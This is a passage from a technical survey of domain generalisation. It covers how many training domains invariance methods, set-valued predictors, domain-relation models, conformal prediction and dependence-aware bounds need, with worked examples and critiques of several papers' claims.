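|---|---|
| $\sigma_2^2$ | $X_1$ alone, the causal predictor |
| $\sigma_Y^2$ | $X_2$ alone |
| $\sigma_1^2$ | a mixture of $X_1$ and $X_2$, the same as plain training |
| $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, independently | none exists |

For the third row, Eastwood and colleagues give the causal predictor as the answer whenever $\sigma_Y < \sigma_2$. This is inconsistent with the error formula, because the best weight on $X_2$ is $\sigma_Y^2/(\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_2^2)$, which is never zero.

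In the second row, a method that looks for invariant coefficients instead of invariant risks can still recover $X_1$. Eastwood and colleagues argue that $X_2$ is the better choice there for stable performance, because the causal predictor's error is $\sigma_Y^2$, which can grow without limit. "Invariant" can therefore refer to coefficients or to risks, and a user has to know which kind of invariance will hold in the new domains.

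### Many misleading features

Images have far more than one misleading feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out how many domains invariant risk minimisation needs in that case. In their model, the label is $+1$ or $-1$. Some hidden features have the same relation to the label in every domain. Another $d_s$ features, often called spurious, are centred on $+\mu_e$ or $-\mu_e$ depending on the label, with noise variance $\sigma_e^2$, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ vary with the domain $e$. The learner sees a linear mixture of all the features and has unlimited data in each domain.

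A weighted sum of spurious features with weights $u$ has the same best classifier in every training domain, and so passes the method's test, if, for some constant $c$,

$$u \cdot \mu_e = c\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every training domain } e.$$

This gives $m$ equations in $d_s$ unknowns, so a solution generally exists when $m \le d_s$. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the method then relies on spurious features, because doing so lowers its training risk. When $m > d_s$, barring degenerate cases, it finds the best predictor that uses only invariant features.

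Suppose there are two spurious features with $\sigma_e^2 = 1$ and two training hospitals with $\mu_1 = (2, 1)$ and $\mu_2 = (1, 2)$. The sum of the features, divided by $\sqrt2$, is centred on $\pm 2.12$ in both hospitals. A classifier that uses only this sum is right 98% of the time in each, so it looks like the better choice if the best classifier using only the invariant features is right 84% of the time. In a new hospital with $\mu = (-2, -1)$, the classifier that uses the sum is right 2% of the time. A third training hospital with $\mu_3 = (1, -1)$ would have exposed the problem, since only the weighted sum with zero weights has the same centre in all three.

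By this count, the 243 training cameras of iWildCam could deal with at most 242 spurious features, and only if the features were linear. For cases where the learner's input is a non-linear function of the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training domains but behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor elsewhere. In high dimensions, the method's penalty is almost the same for this predictor as for a truly invariant one. Training may not find this predictor, but the objective can rule it out only if the training domains roughly cover the possible ones.

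Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of the method can also miss natural invariances in very simple problems and do worse than plain training. They find it extremely fragile to sampling.

A stronger assumption greatly reduces the number of domains needed. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) keeps the linear model but assumes that the spurious features' covariance matrix in each domain is an arbitrary matrix plus an independent random one. Within each label, the invariant features still have the same mean and covariance in every domain. The algorithm takes a small group of domains and finds the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances match across the group. It then discards the rest and repeats the search with a new group.

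Some spurious combinations will match in the first group by coincidence, but few will also match in the next. Each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions, so a thousand dimensions take roughly ten rounds. Chen and colleagues state that the number of domains grows as $\log d_s$. In their proof, the number needed per round can also grow logarithmically, so $\log^2 d_s$ is a safer reading, which is still far below $d_s$ when $d_s$ is large. They also prove that plain training and invariant risk minimisation can fail in this model with $d_s$ domains or fewer.

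In a simulation with three invariant and 32 spurious features, the algorithm had the highest test accuracy for a given number of domains, from 3 to 15. The data came from a model very close to the assumed one. Chen and colleagues mention another algorithm that needs only a constant number of domains, but call it extremely brittle because it depends so heavily on the model. Fewer domains are thus needed mostly because the learner already knows more about the model.

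This approach also still needs independence between domains. If several hospitals shared the random part of their covariances, a coincidence in one group could recur in the next. The matching assumption can fail even when causal invariance holds. In the toxin example, if only the spread of exposure differs between hospitals, the distribution of exposure among equally ill patients differs too, so feature matching could discard the true cause.

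### Restricting the shape of each domain

Causal assumptions restrict what changes between domains, whereas *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* restricts the distribution within each domain. It studies predictors that can output several labels at once, such as two possible diagnoses. A label's recall is the share of its true cases in which the output includes that label. A predictor succeeds on a domain if every label's recall reaches a required level, such as 90%.

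Without restrictions on how domains differ, no number of training domains makes success rates reliable for all linear predictors at once when there are two or more input features. This is because linear predictors can then shatter any number of domains, meaning they can produce every pattern of success and failure on them. With a single feature, they can shatter at most twice as many domains as there are labels.

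This is because moving a cutoff in one direction along a line either only adds cases or only removes them, so recall crosses 90% at most once. In a plane, the boundary can also rotate, and as it does, recall can cross 90% any number of times, at angles that differ between domains.

The domain shattering dimension of Dwork and colleagues stays finite for linear predictors because it doesn't count differences in error below a fixed margin. The negative result has no such margin, so a recall of 89.99% counts as failure and 90.01% as success. A user who can accept a small margin may therefore need fewer domains than the negative result implies.

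The positive result assumes that, for each label, the inputs have a normal distribution in every domain, with a covariance matrix that is the same everywhere up to a scaling factor. Suppose a linear predictor includes a label when $w \cdot x + b \ge 0$. Its recall is at least $1-\gamma$ exactly when

$$w\cdot\mu_e + b \;\ge\; z\, s_e \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w},$$

where $\mu_e$ is the mean of the inputs for that label in domain $e$, $s_e^2\Sigma$ their covariance and $z$ the $(1-\gamma)$-quantile of the standard normal distribution. For a fixed predictor, this is a linear condition on $\mu_e$ and $s_e$. Each domain has become a point with one more coordinate than there are input features, and ordinary learning theory applies.

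If a linear predictor succeeds in all training domains, it then fails in at most a share $\epsilon$ of new ones, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the number of training domains is of order

$$\frac{L^2\big(p + \log(L/\delta)\big)}{\epsilon^2},$$

for $L$ labels and $p$ input features. With two labels, 50 features, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, this is about 21,500 domains if the unknown constant is 1. The restriction has turned an infinite count into a finite one, but not a small one. Part of the excess is avoidable, because the predictor succeeds in every training domain, a situation in which the count should grow only as $1/\epsilon$, up to logarithms. And the domains must still be i.i.d.

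The same paper tests a training method, SET-COVER, that keeps the output sets small while requiring 90% recall for every label in every training domain. The table shows the share of new domains that reached this target.

| Dataset | Plain training | SET-COVER | Typical number of labels in SET-COVER's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, with patients as domains | 63% | 71% | 1.05 |
| FMoW, three most common classes | 8% | 72% | 1.10 |
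| iWildCam, three most common classes | 71% | 82% | 1.01 |

Only the FMoW difference is large compared with the variation between runs. The experiments used neural networks on images and text, so they support the method but do not test the normality assumption. In separate simulations, the method still worked when each domain had a different random covariance matrix.

### Do large shifts help plain training?

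Zheng and Teng (2026) propose in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that large differences between training domains push plain training towards an invariant predictor. This would explain why plain training sometimes matches specialised methods when there are few domains.

They begin with nearly the same linear example as Eastwood and colleagues. Plain training gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma_Y^2/(\sigma_Y^2 + \bar\sigma_2^2)$, where $\bar\sigma_2^2$ is the average of $\sigma_2^2$ over the training domains. Their synthetic data have $\sigma_Y^2 = 1$, so the weight is 0.33 with three domains where $\sigma_2^2$ is 1, 2 and 3, and 0.06 with thirty domains where $\sigma_2^2$ runs from 1 to 30.

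But this improvement comes from the extra noise, not from the differences between domains, since a single domain with $\sigma_2^2 = 15.5$ also gives a weight of 0.06.

Their ColoredMNIST comparison has the same problem. Colour matches the label for 90% and 50% of digits in one pair of training domains, and for 90% and 80% in the other. Shape is 75% accurate, so pooled training favours shape in the first pair, where colour averages 70%, and colour in the second, where it averages 85%. A pair with 100% and 70% would differ more than the second pair, but colour would still average 85%, so pooled training would still favour it.

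The main theorem does not rescue the claim. It limits the share of domains in which an estimate departs from the true labelling to

$$1 - \frac{D + \ln 2}{\ln(m-1)} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $D$ is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between any two training domains. Zheng and Teng state this for any estimate whatsoever, including one that ignores the data and is always wrong, so it cannot be true. Since $D$ is only an upper limit, the domains could even be identical. The first part of the formula looks like Fano's inequality, which gives a lower limit on error, not an upper one.

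Even if the theorem is correct as stated, it requires $m \ge 2e^D + 1$ domains, which is 298 for $D = 5$ and many more if larger shifts are permitted. Zheng and Teng also argue that plain training finds an invariant predictor when the causal relation is linear and noiseless. That is safe if no input is an effect of $Y$, but then one domain is already enough.

### Known similarity between domains

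All the invariance methods look for one predictor that works in every domain, and sometimes none exists. *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes D3G, which builds a different predictor for each new domain using information about how it relates to the old ones. For example, in drug discovery each protein can be a domain, and the task is to predict how strongly a molecule binds to it. Laboratory tests on a new protein are expensive, but researchers may already know which proteins it resembles or interacts with.

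D3G trains a network with a shared feature extractor and a separate output layer, or head, for each training domain. For an input $x$ from a new domain $t$, it averages the predictions of all the heads:

$$\hat f^{(t)}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^m a_{it}\, f^{(i)}(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^m a_{it}}.$$

The weight $a_{it}$ measures how closely domains $i$ and $t$ are related. It combines a fixed relation, such as a link in a protein network or the distance between two countries, with one that a small network learns from descriptions of the domains. During training, an additional loss penalises the weighted average of the other heads for wrong predictions of each domain's labels, which helps domains with little data.

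The theory describes each domain by $r$ numbers between 0 and 1. It assumes that the best heads of two domains differ by at most a constant times the distance between their descriptions. In the simplified version that Yao and colleagues analyse, training domains within a distance $B$ of the new one get equal weight and the others get none. The bound on excess risk has one part that grows with $B$, because more distant domains are less relevant, and another that shrinks as $mB^r$ grows, because more training domains lie within that distance.

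The number of training domains needed grows exponentially with $r$. Suppose the descriptions are independent and uniformly distributed, and a useful neighbour must be within 0.1 of the new domain on every coordinate. The table gives the number of training domains needed for a 95% chance of at least one such neighbour, if the new domain is not near an edge.

| Numbers describing each domain | Training domains needed |
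|---|---|
| 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 74 |
| 3 | 373 |
| 5 | 9,361 |

Knowing how similar domains are reduces the number needed only if a few numbers can describe how they differ. Time is the simplest case because it is a single number, although the training data for a future year can come only from earlier years. The theory still assumes that domains are sampled at random, but its argument mainly requires training domains close to the new one, which a researcher could choose deliberately.

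Yao and colleagues first tested D3G on an artificial dataset with 15 domains, five each for training, tuning and testing. Each domain has a key point in the plane, with positive examples around it and negative ones around its mirror image through the origin. If two domains have key points on opposite sides of the origin, the same input has opposite labels in them, so no single predictor can work in both. Group DRO learned a nearly straight boundary that failed on the test domains. D3G, which had the angles of the key points, did well on most test domains but not on those without a nearby training domain, as expected from the theory.

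*Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations* also uses real data on temperatures, land use and protein binding. Across the synthetic and real datasets, it reports an average improvement of 10.6% over the best earlier method. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the other methods were given the domain descriptions as extra inputs. In an appendix, clustering replaces missing domain labels, and the model learns relations from the data when there are no descriptions. Both variants did worse than the full method, so the outside information seems to add something beyond the training data.

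### Can such assumptions be justified?

Eastwood and colleagues object that such restrictions are "difficult to justify and impossible to test". They extend this objection even to the assumption that the mechanism behind $Y$ never changes, which their own recovery theorem requires. They present i.i.d. domains as the weaker and more flexible assumption.

Treating domains as i.i.d. is also an assumption, and Eastwood and colleagues admit that it is rarely true. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* adds that it is reasonable to expect data from different environments to share some structure. Subject knowledge can also support a particular causal claim. For example, a symptom score recorded after an illness began did not cause the illness, whatever the data look like. Eastwood and colleagues note that practitioners can often tell in advance that an input is not an effect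 of $Y$, and then do not need a domain that shifts that input.

The assumption can be tested. In the toxin example, it implies that the causal predictor should also have an error of 2 in a third hospital, so an error of 3 there on a large sample would show that the assumption is false. Passing the test proves much less. If the predictor passes in thirty independently drawn hospitals, we can be 95% confident only that it would pass in at least 90% of hospitals, and that inference uses the i.i.d. assumption.

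One advantage of the i.i.d. assumption is that sampling domains at random from a list can make it very nearly true, whereas no sampling plan can make the mechanism behind an illness the same everywhere. But a biological mechanism may well still hold in 2035, and a random sample taken today cannot include data from 2035.

For hospitals on an existing list, a researcher can combine the two by using a causal assumption to train on a few hospitals and then certifying the finished model on randomly drawn held-out ones. If the causal assumption is wrong, the certificate will probably show a high risk. No such certificate is available for hospitals in 2035, so a researcher can be no more confident in the model than in the assumption.

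## Guarantees for exchangeable domains

The failure probability of a certificate from held-out domains comes from multiplying probabilities, which requires the domains to be independent draws or a random sample from a list. A weaker certificate needs fewer domains and requires only that they be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not matter.

### The rank argument

Take a predictor that somebody fixed in advance. Let $R_1, \dots, R_m$ be its risks in $m$ held-out domains and $R_{m+1}$ its risk in a new one, and sort all $m+1$ risks by size. If the domains are exchangeable and no two risks are equal, the new risk is equally likely to be in each of the $m+1$ positions. It is at most the $k$-th smallest held-out risk, $R_{(k)}$, exactly when it is in one of the first $k$ positions. Therefore

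$$\Pr\big(R_{m+1} \le R_{(k)}\big) = \frac{k}{m+1}.$$

Ties can only raise this probability. With $k = m$, the largest held-out risk bounds the new one with probability $m/(m+1)$, so 9 domains give a 90% guarantee, 19 give 95% and 99 give 99%. Five domains give at most 83%. Extra domains allow a tighter bound at the same level. For example, with 99 domains, the 90th smallest risk bounds the new one with probability 90%.

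These counts are about a third of the 29 and 299 domains that a training-conditional guarantee needs for 90% and 99%. The rank argument gives only a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over draws of the held-out domains. For i.i.d. domains with a continuous risk distribution, we can calculate how much the share of new domains below the threshold varies between draws. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) proves, for single observations instead of domains, that this share has a Beta$(k, m+1-k)$ distribution over calibration draws.

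For the largest of nine risks, the probability that this share is below $x$ is $x^9$. The share averages 90%, but it is below 90% in 39% of draws and below 72% in 5% of them. With 99 domains and $k = 90$, the average is still 90%, but the standard deviation falls from 9 percentage points to 3. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) notes that checking the share on a limited number of new cases adds binomial noise.

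### Estimated risks and retrained predictors

The rank argument applies directly to risks measured on finite samples if the user measures the new domain in the same way as the others. If the held-out hospitals supply 1,000 patients each and the new one supplies 20, the new hospital's measured risk varies more and may exceed the bound too often. Measuring each held-out hospital on 20 randomly chosen patients makes the measured risks exchangeable again.

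A bound on the true risk needs a margin for measurement error, as in the i.i.d. case. With 19 held-out domains and 1,000 independent samples in each, the largest measured error rate plus 0.043 bounds the new domain's true error rate with probability at least 92.5%. The rank argument fails with probability 5% and the margin with probability at most 2.5%.

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, extend the argument to predictors that are retrained on different domains. They train on every possible choice of $r$ of the $m$ domains, test on each remaining domain, and pool all the errors. If the method is then trained on a random choice of $r$ domains, its error in a new domain is at most the $\tau$-quantile of the pool with probability at least

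$$\tau\,\frac{m-r}{m+1}.$$

The factor after $\tau$ is the share of train-and-test combinations among $m+1$ domains that leave out the new one. The guarantee works well for small $r$, but with 44 domains and $r = 22$ it is below 50% for every $\tau$. Training once on 22 random domains and holding out the other 22 gives a guarantee of 96%.

Andrews and colleagues used 44 groups of experimental subjects as domains and predicted the certain payment that people value as much as a given gamble. They divided each error by the lowest error that any of the compared methods achieved when fitted to the new group. With $r = 1$, the 81% forecast interval for this ratio was 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, an economic model of choice under risk, and 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method. But when training and test data came from the same group, the flexible methods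 were slightly better in most groups.

Thirty of the 44 groups came from one paper, so the intervals apply to new groups only if they come from a similar mix of papers. Treating each of the 14 papers as one domain gave qualitatively similar results.

### A hidden factor that all domains share

Exchangeable domains can depend strongly on one another. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) gives an example in which one of two success probabilities is chosen at random, with equal odds, and then used for every draw. The order of the draws does not matter, but early draws help predict later ones because they are evidence of which probability is in use.

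De Finetti's theorem shows that every infinite exchangeable sequence has this structure. A hidden factor $\theta$ takes a random value once, and the domains are then i.i.d. from a distribution $Q_\theta$:

$$P(e_1, \dots, e_m) = \int Q_\theta(e_1)\cdots Q_\theta(e_m)\, d\mu(\theta),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the factor. De Finetti proved this for binary variables in the 1930s, and Hewitt and Savage later extended it to much more general ones.

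For hospitals in one national system, $\theta$ could stand for the funding rules, diagnosis coding and software they share. Earlier, a shared influence like this made a hundred hospitals only as informative as about nine independent ones for estimating average risk across systems. It does no harm here because the new hospital shares it. Given $\theta$, the hospitals are i.i.d., so even the training-conditional guarantee from 29 held-out hospitals applies to new hospitals in that system.

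A hospital in another country may have a different $\theta$. Suppose each country has a good or a bad coding rule with equal probability, independently of other countries. The risk lies between 0.05 and 0.15 in hospitals with the good rule and between 0.25 and 0.35 in those with the bad one. The largest of nine risks in one country bounds the risk of a tenth hospital there with probability 90%. It bounds the risk of a hospital in another country with probability only 70%, because in a quarter of cases the first country has the good rule and the second the bad one. Measuring 99 hospitals in the first country raises this probability only to 74.5%, because they all share one value of $\theta$.

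Real hospital systems are finite, and de Finetti's theorem can fail for finite sequences. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) repeats a counterexample. Suppose exactly one of two hospitals has a faulty scanner, and each is equally likely to have it. The pair is exchangeable. But if the hospitals were i.i.d. given some fault probability $p$, $p$ would have to be 0 to rule out two faulty scanners and 1 to rule out two working ones, which is a contradiction.

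The theorem remains approximately true for a small sample from a long list. Drawing with replacement differs from drawing without it only if some hospital comes up twice, which for $k$ draws from $N$ hospitals has probability at most $k(k-1)/(2N)$. For 30 held-out hospitals and one new one from a list of 5,000, the probability of any event differs between the two methods by at most 9.3 percentage points. If only success or failure at each hospital matters, a sharper bound by Diaconis and Freedman, which Gavalakis and colleagues review, lowers this limit to 2.5 points.

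The rank argument holds exactly for finite lists without de Finetti's theorem, but a training-conditional guarantee may not. Suppose a system has exactly 100 hospitals and a researcher measures 99 of them, chosen at random. The 90th smallest risk bounds the risk in the last hospital with probability 90%. If the domains were i.i.d., we could also be 95% confident that it bounds the risk in at least 84% of new ones. Here only one hospital is left, and the bound fails for it in 10% of draws, so the 95% guarantee does not hold.

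### Conformal prediction with grouped data

Conformal prediction uses the rank argument to put an interval around a single prediction. Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and we measure its largest absolute error on 19 patients who were not in the training data. If these patients and a new one are exchangeable, the new patient's stay will be within that error of the model's prediction with probability at least 95%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that this holds however poor the model is, though a poor model gives wide intervals.

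The guarantee can fail for a patient in a new hospital, since patients in the same hospital tend to resemble one another. Lee and colleagues therefore assume hierarchical exchangeability, which means that hospitals are exchangeable and so are the patients within each hospital. Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, gives each of $m$ calibration hospitals a total weight of $1/(m+1)$, divided equally among its patients' errors. The remaining $1/(m+1)$ goes to an infinitely large error, which stands in for the new hospital. For 95% coverage, the margin around each prediction is the smallest error with at least 95% of the weight at or below it.

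With ten calibration hospitals, 9% of the weight is at infinity, so a 95% interval is infinitely wide. The method needs 19 hospitals for a finite 95% interval, the same number as in the rank argument, however many patients each hospital has.

The infinite error is necessary with few groups. In a simulation with ten calibration groups of two observations each and a target coverage of 80%, an earlier method that omits it covered 76.6% of new observations, while hierarchical conformal prediction covered 85.5%. Another valid method, which applies ordinary conformal prediction to one random observation from each group, covered 81.8%, but its coverage varied more between runs because it discards data.

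### Covering most of a new domain

Intervals that cover one new patient with 90% probability may still fail completely in a tenth of hospitals, just as a model with a low average error can. In *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) also consider the stronger guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the intervals cover at least a stated share of the observations in the new domain, such as 95%. This guarantee only requires the domains' complete samples to be exchangeable, so patients within a hospital may depend on one another in any way.

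Their split conformal method has four steps:

1. Divide the domains at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train a predictor on the training domains.
3. In each calibration domain, find the error level that covers about 95% of observations.
4. Sort these levels and choose one by the rank argument, so that a new domain's level is no higher with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The resulting interval is the prediction plus or minus the chosen level, and the guarantee is again marginal.

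When domains are scarce, Duchi and colleagues offer a second method, the jackknife-minmax. It leaves out each domain in turn, trains on the others and measures the error level on the one left out. The interval runs from the lowest of the $m$ predictions minus the chosen error level to the highest plus that level. Every domain contributes to both training and calibration, but the method requires training $m$ predictors and often gives wider intervals.

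In one experiment, Duchi and colleagues used 15 electrodes that measure dopamine, with roughly 20,000 observations from each. They chose five at random for training and calibration, tested on the other ten, and repeated this 100 times. When they varied the share of observations to cover, they set $\delta$ to 0.33, because smaller values produced intervals spanning the entire possible range of 0 to 2,000 nanomolar. The rank argument largely explains this for the split method, since dividing five electrodes in half leaves two or three for calibration, which support a probability of at most 67% or 75%. The jackknife-minmax can use all five and reach 83%, and it gave narrower intervals in this experiment.

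The ranking reversed on photographs from 219 wildlife cameras, where the split method gave smaller sets of possible species, with 50 cameras used for training and calibration and 169 for testing. Both methods achieved the required coverage in both experiments, but often with very wide intervals or large sets, especially at small $\delta$, where one or two unusually difficult domains determine the error level for all new ones.

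A few labels from the new domain reduce this problem. Duchi and colleagues estimated the typical size of errors in each domain from 30 labelled observations per electrode or 20 per camera. They divided each domain's errors by its estimate, applied the split method, and multiplied the resulting level by the new domain's estimate. Because they treated all domains the same way, exchangeability still held. The intervals and sets became smaller on average without losing coverage, though the reduction for electrodes was small when the required share was close to 100%.

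Duchi and colleagues prove that if each individual domain is rare, a guarantee for one particular hospital, rather than for a hospital drawn like the others, is essentially impossible without further assumptions. If intervals have constant width within a domain, such a guarantee would require infinitely wide intervals most of the time for some domains.

### Using the first data from a new group

Hierarchical conformal prediction cannot use observations that have already arrived from the new group, because that group is incomplete and so can be distinguished from the complete ones. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem.

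Suppose the new group has $o$ observations so far. The method randomly picks a "donor" from the eligible groups with more than $o$ observations, assigns the donor's size to the new group and removes the donor from calibration. Half of the $o$ observations help adapt the predictor to the new group, and the other half join the calibration data. The new group has fewer observations than its assigned size, and each observation it lacks counts as an infinitely large error.

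With more local data, less weight lies at infinity. In a simulation with ten eligible groups of 21 observations, that weight was

$$\frac{21-o}{10\,(21-\lfloor o/2 \rfloor)}.$$

It falls to 5% at $o = 14$, and 95% intervals are finite from that point on. In the same simulation, the original method gave only infinite intervals with ten calibration groups. Local observations can therefore replace some of the missing groups.

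Mallick and colleagues also predicted the annual incomes of full-time workers in California who had immigrated since 2000, with 212 geographic areas as the groups. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 20 reference areas and one new area at random, which made the areas exchangeable by design. The target coverage was 90%.

| Observations from the new area | Coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
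| None, original method | 98.3% | $531,000 |
| 0 | 98.3% | $523,000 |
| 5 | 97.0% | $316,000 |
| 10 | 96.3% | $248,000 |
| 15 | 95.0% | $201,000 |
| 20 | 93.8% | $175,000 |

Using 20 local observations made the intervals 67% narrower than those of the original method. Much of this gain comes from the local data alone, since ordinary conformal prediction on the same 20 observations gave intervals with an average width of $211,000. But with 15 or fewer observations, ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite intervals.

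The new method, unlike the original, assumes that a group's size is unrelated to its data distribution. Hospital data could easily violate this assumption, for example if large teaching hospitals treat sicker patients. Moderate violations had little effect in experiments by Mallick and colleagues, but the guarantee no longer applies when the assumption fails.

### Independence only between training and test domains

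*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* relaxes the i.i.d. assumption differently. It allows dependence within the set of training domains and within the set of test domains, but requires the two sets to be independent of each other. Every domain must still come from the same $Q$.

One of its theorems concerns the gap between a trained predictor's average risk in the training domains, $L_s$, and its average risk over $Q$, $L$. For losses between 0 and 1, it states that

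$$\Pr\big(|L_s - L| \ge \epsilon\big) \le \frac{1}{\epsilon\sqrt2}\cdot\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sqrt{I(W; D_i)} + \frac1\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|L_D - L\big|.$$

The mutual information $I(W; D_i)$ measures how much information the trained predictor $W$ contains about training domain $D_i$. $L_D$ is the predictor's risk in a new domain drawn from $Q$, so the last term measures how much the predictor's risk varies between domains.

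That term does not shrink as $m$ grows. Suppose a predictor has a risk of 0.1 in half of all domains and 0.3 in the other half. Even if it contains no information about its training domains, the bound allows a 50% chance of a gap of at least 0.2. A bound under this assumption cannot in general improve with $m$, because all the training domains could be copies of a single draw. If the training domains are independent, the sum of the individual terms $I(W; D_i)$ is at most the total information $W$ contains about them. If that total stays fixed as $m$ grows, the first part of the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$.

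A second theorem, for test domains, bounds the probability of a large gap by how much information an observation gives about its domain. More test domains tighten this bound only if the domains are i.i.d.

The paper's assumption is weaker than assuming i.i.d. domains but is often false, although the paper says that it "should be trivially satisfied in practice". For example, training and test hospitals in the same national system are not independent, because they share a hidden factor. The rank argument allows this dependence.

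The relaxed assumption can also hold without exchangeability. Suppose nine training hospitals all use scanners from one randomly chosen company, and the test hospital uses scanners from another company, chosen independently. If the risk depends almost entirely on the company, the test hospital's risk is higher than all nine training hospitals' risks about half the time, not 10% of the time.

### Why time order usually breaks exchangeability

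If years were exchangeable, next year's risk would be equally likely to take any rank among the observed risks, so after nine years it would have a 10% chance of being the highest. Years with a trend are not exchangeable. If a model's risk rises every year as its training data age, next year's risk is certain to be the highest.

Dependence without a trend can have a similar effect. Suppose the risk follows a random walk, moving up or down from its last value by a random amount, with both directions equally likely. The probability that the next value exceeds all $m$ earlier ones is then

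$$\binom{2m}{m}\Big/4^m.$$

The chance that the next year sets a new high is 18.5% after nine years and 5.7% after 99, compared with 10% and 1% for exchangeable years. The bound fails too often because a new high is more likely when the previous year was close to the record.

Randomly dividing past years into training and held-out years makes the held-out years exchangeable with the other past years. It doesn't make the next year exchangeable with them, because the next year wasn't included in the random division.

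Andrews and colleagues note that data from before and after a policy change are unlikely to be exchangeable either, but that their results still apply when there are many independent before-and-after pairs. For example, suppose 19 hospitals replaced their record software at different times, and each has a model trained on data from before its software changed. If these hospitals and a twentieth are exchangeable, there is a 95% probability that the error in the twentieth after the change will be no larger than the largest of the other 19 errors after the change.

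## Guarantees when dependence between domains fades or is confined to known groups

Consecutive months at one hospital are neither independent nor exchangeable, but we can still learn what a typical month is like from a long record if each month's influence on later ones fades. Similarly, hospitals with different owners may be independent even when hospitals with the same owner are not. As long as the domain distribution $Q$ stays fixed, both kinds of dependence only lower the effective number of domains.

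### Measuring how fast dependence fades

Suppose each month at a hospital is a domain and we have 240 months. Each month there is a 20% chance that the hospital changes its equipment and routines, in which case that month's data distribution is a fresh draw from $Q$. Otherwise it stays the same as the month before. Each month taken by itself is then a draw from $Q$, and for any fixed predictor the risks in two months $k$ apart have correlation $0.8^k$.

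The usual measure of fading dependence is the $\beta$-mixing coefficient. Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, define it as

$$\beta(k) = \sup_t \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_A \big|\Pr(A \mid \text{everything up to time } t) - \Pr(A)\big|\Big],$$

where $A$ can be any event that depends only on what happens from time $t+k$ onwards. The inner supremum finds the event whose probability changes most once we know the past, and the expectation averages over possible pasts. A sequence is $\beta$-mixing if $\beta(k)$ falls to zero as $k$ grows. In the hospital example, the past matters $k$ months later only if no change has happened in between, so $\beta(k) = 0.8^k$ (provided that no single domain has positive probability under $Q$). A national funding rule that varied at random between countries but never changed over time would prevent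 mixing, because $\beta(k)$ would never reach zero.

### The blocking argument

Blocking turns a theorem about independent data into one about mixing data. For the 240 months it works as follows:

1. Cut the sequence into 20 blocks of 12 months.
2. Keep every other block, which leaves 10 blocks with a year between them.
3. Treat the 10 blocks as independent and apply the theorem to them.
4. Add a penalty to the theorem's failure probability for the dependence that remains.

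The penalty is $(b-1)\,\beta(g)$ for $b$ kept blocks, where $g$ is the number of steps from the end of one block to the start of the next. It comes from a coupling argument, which constructs $b$ independent blocks that match the real ones except with at most this probability. Each of the $b-1$ gaps contributes one $\beta(g)$.

In the example, the last month of one kept block comes 13 months before the first month of the next, so the penalty is $9 \times 0.8^{13}$, or 0.49. The guarantee may then fail about half the time, which makes it useless. Using only the first month of each kept block widens the spacing to 24 months and cuts the penalty to 0.042. The table shows how strongly both penalties depend on $\phi$, the chance that a month repeats the previous one, and a penalty above 1 means there is no guarantee.

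| φ | Penalty with whole blocks | Penalty with one month per kept block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.042 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

Mohri and Rostamizadeh's 2009 bound for $\beta$-mixing sequences has the same limitation. *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (2019) gives the condition that the failure probability must exceed $2(b-1)\beta(a)$ for blocks of length $a$. With $\phi = 0.8$ and 12-month blocks, this threshold is 1.24, which is above 1, so the bound does not apply.

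### A quantile bound for dependent months

There appears to be no published quantile-risk bound for dependent domains. The following one is a derivation that puts blocking in front of the DKW inequality. Take a predictor that somebody fixed in advance, and let $\hat F_b$ be the empirical distribution function of its risk in $b$ months spaced $s$ apart. After the coupling, DKW applies to $b$ independent risks, so

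$$\Pr\Big[\sup_t\big|\hat F_b(t) - F_f(t)\big| > \eta\Big] \le 2e^{-2b\eta^2} + (b-1)\,\beta(s).$$

At $\phi = 0.8$ and 95% confidence, the dependence penalty for ten months spaced 24 months apart uses up 0.042 of the permitted failure probability of 0.05. This raises the error bound from 0.43, the value for ten independent months, to 0.53.

The simpler certificate based on the largest risk does better. It fails with probability at most $\alpha^b + (b-1)\beta(s)$. So with nine months spaced 29 months apart, the largest of the nine risks is an upper bound on the 0.69-quantile at 95% confidence. The largest of all 240 risks is at least as high, so it is also a valid bound.

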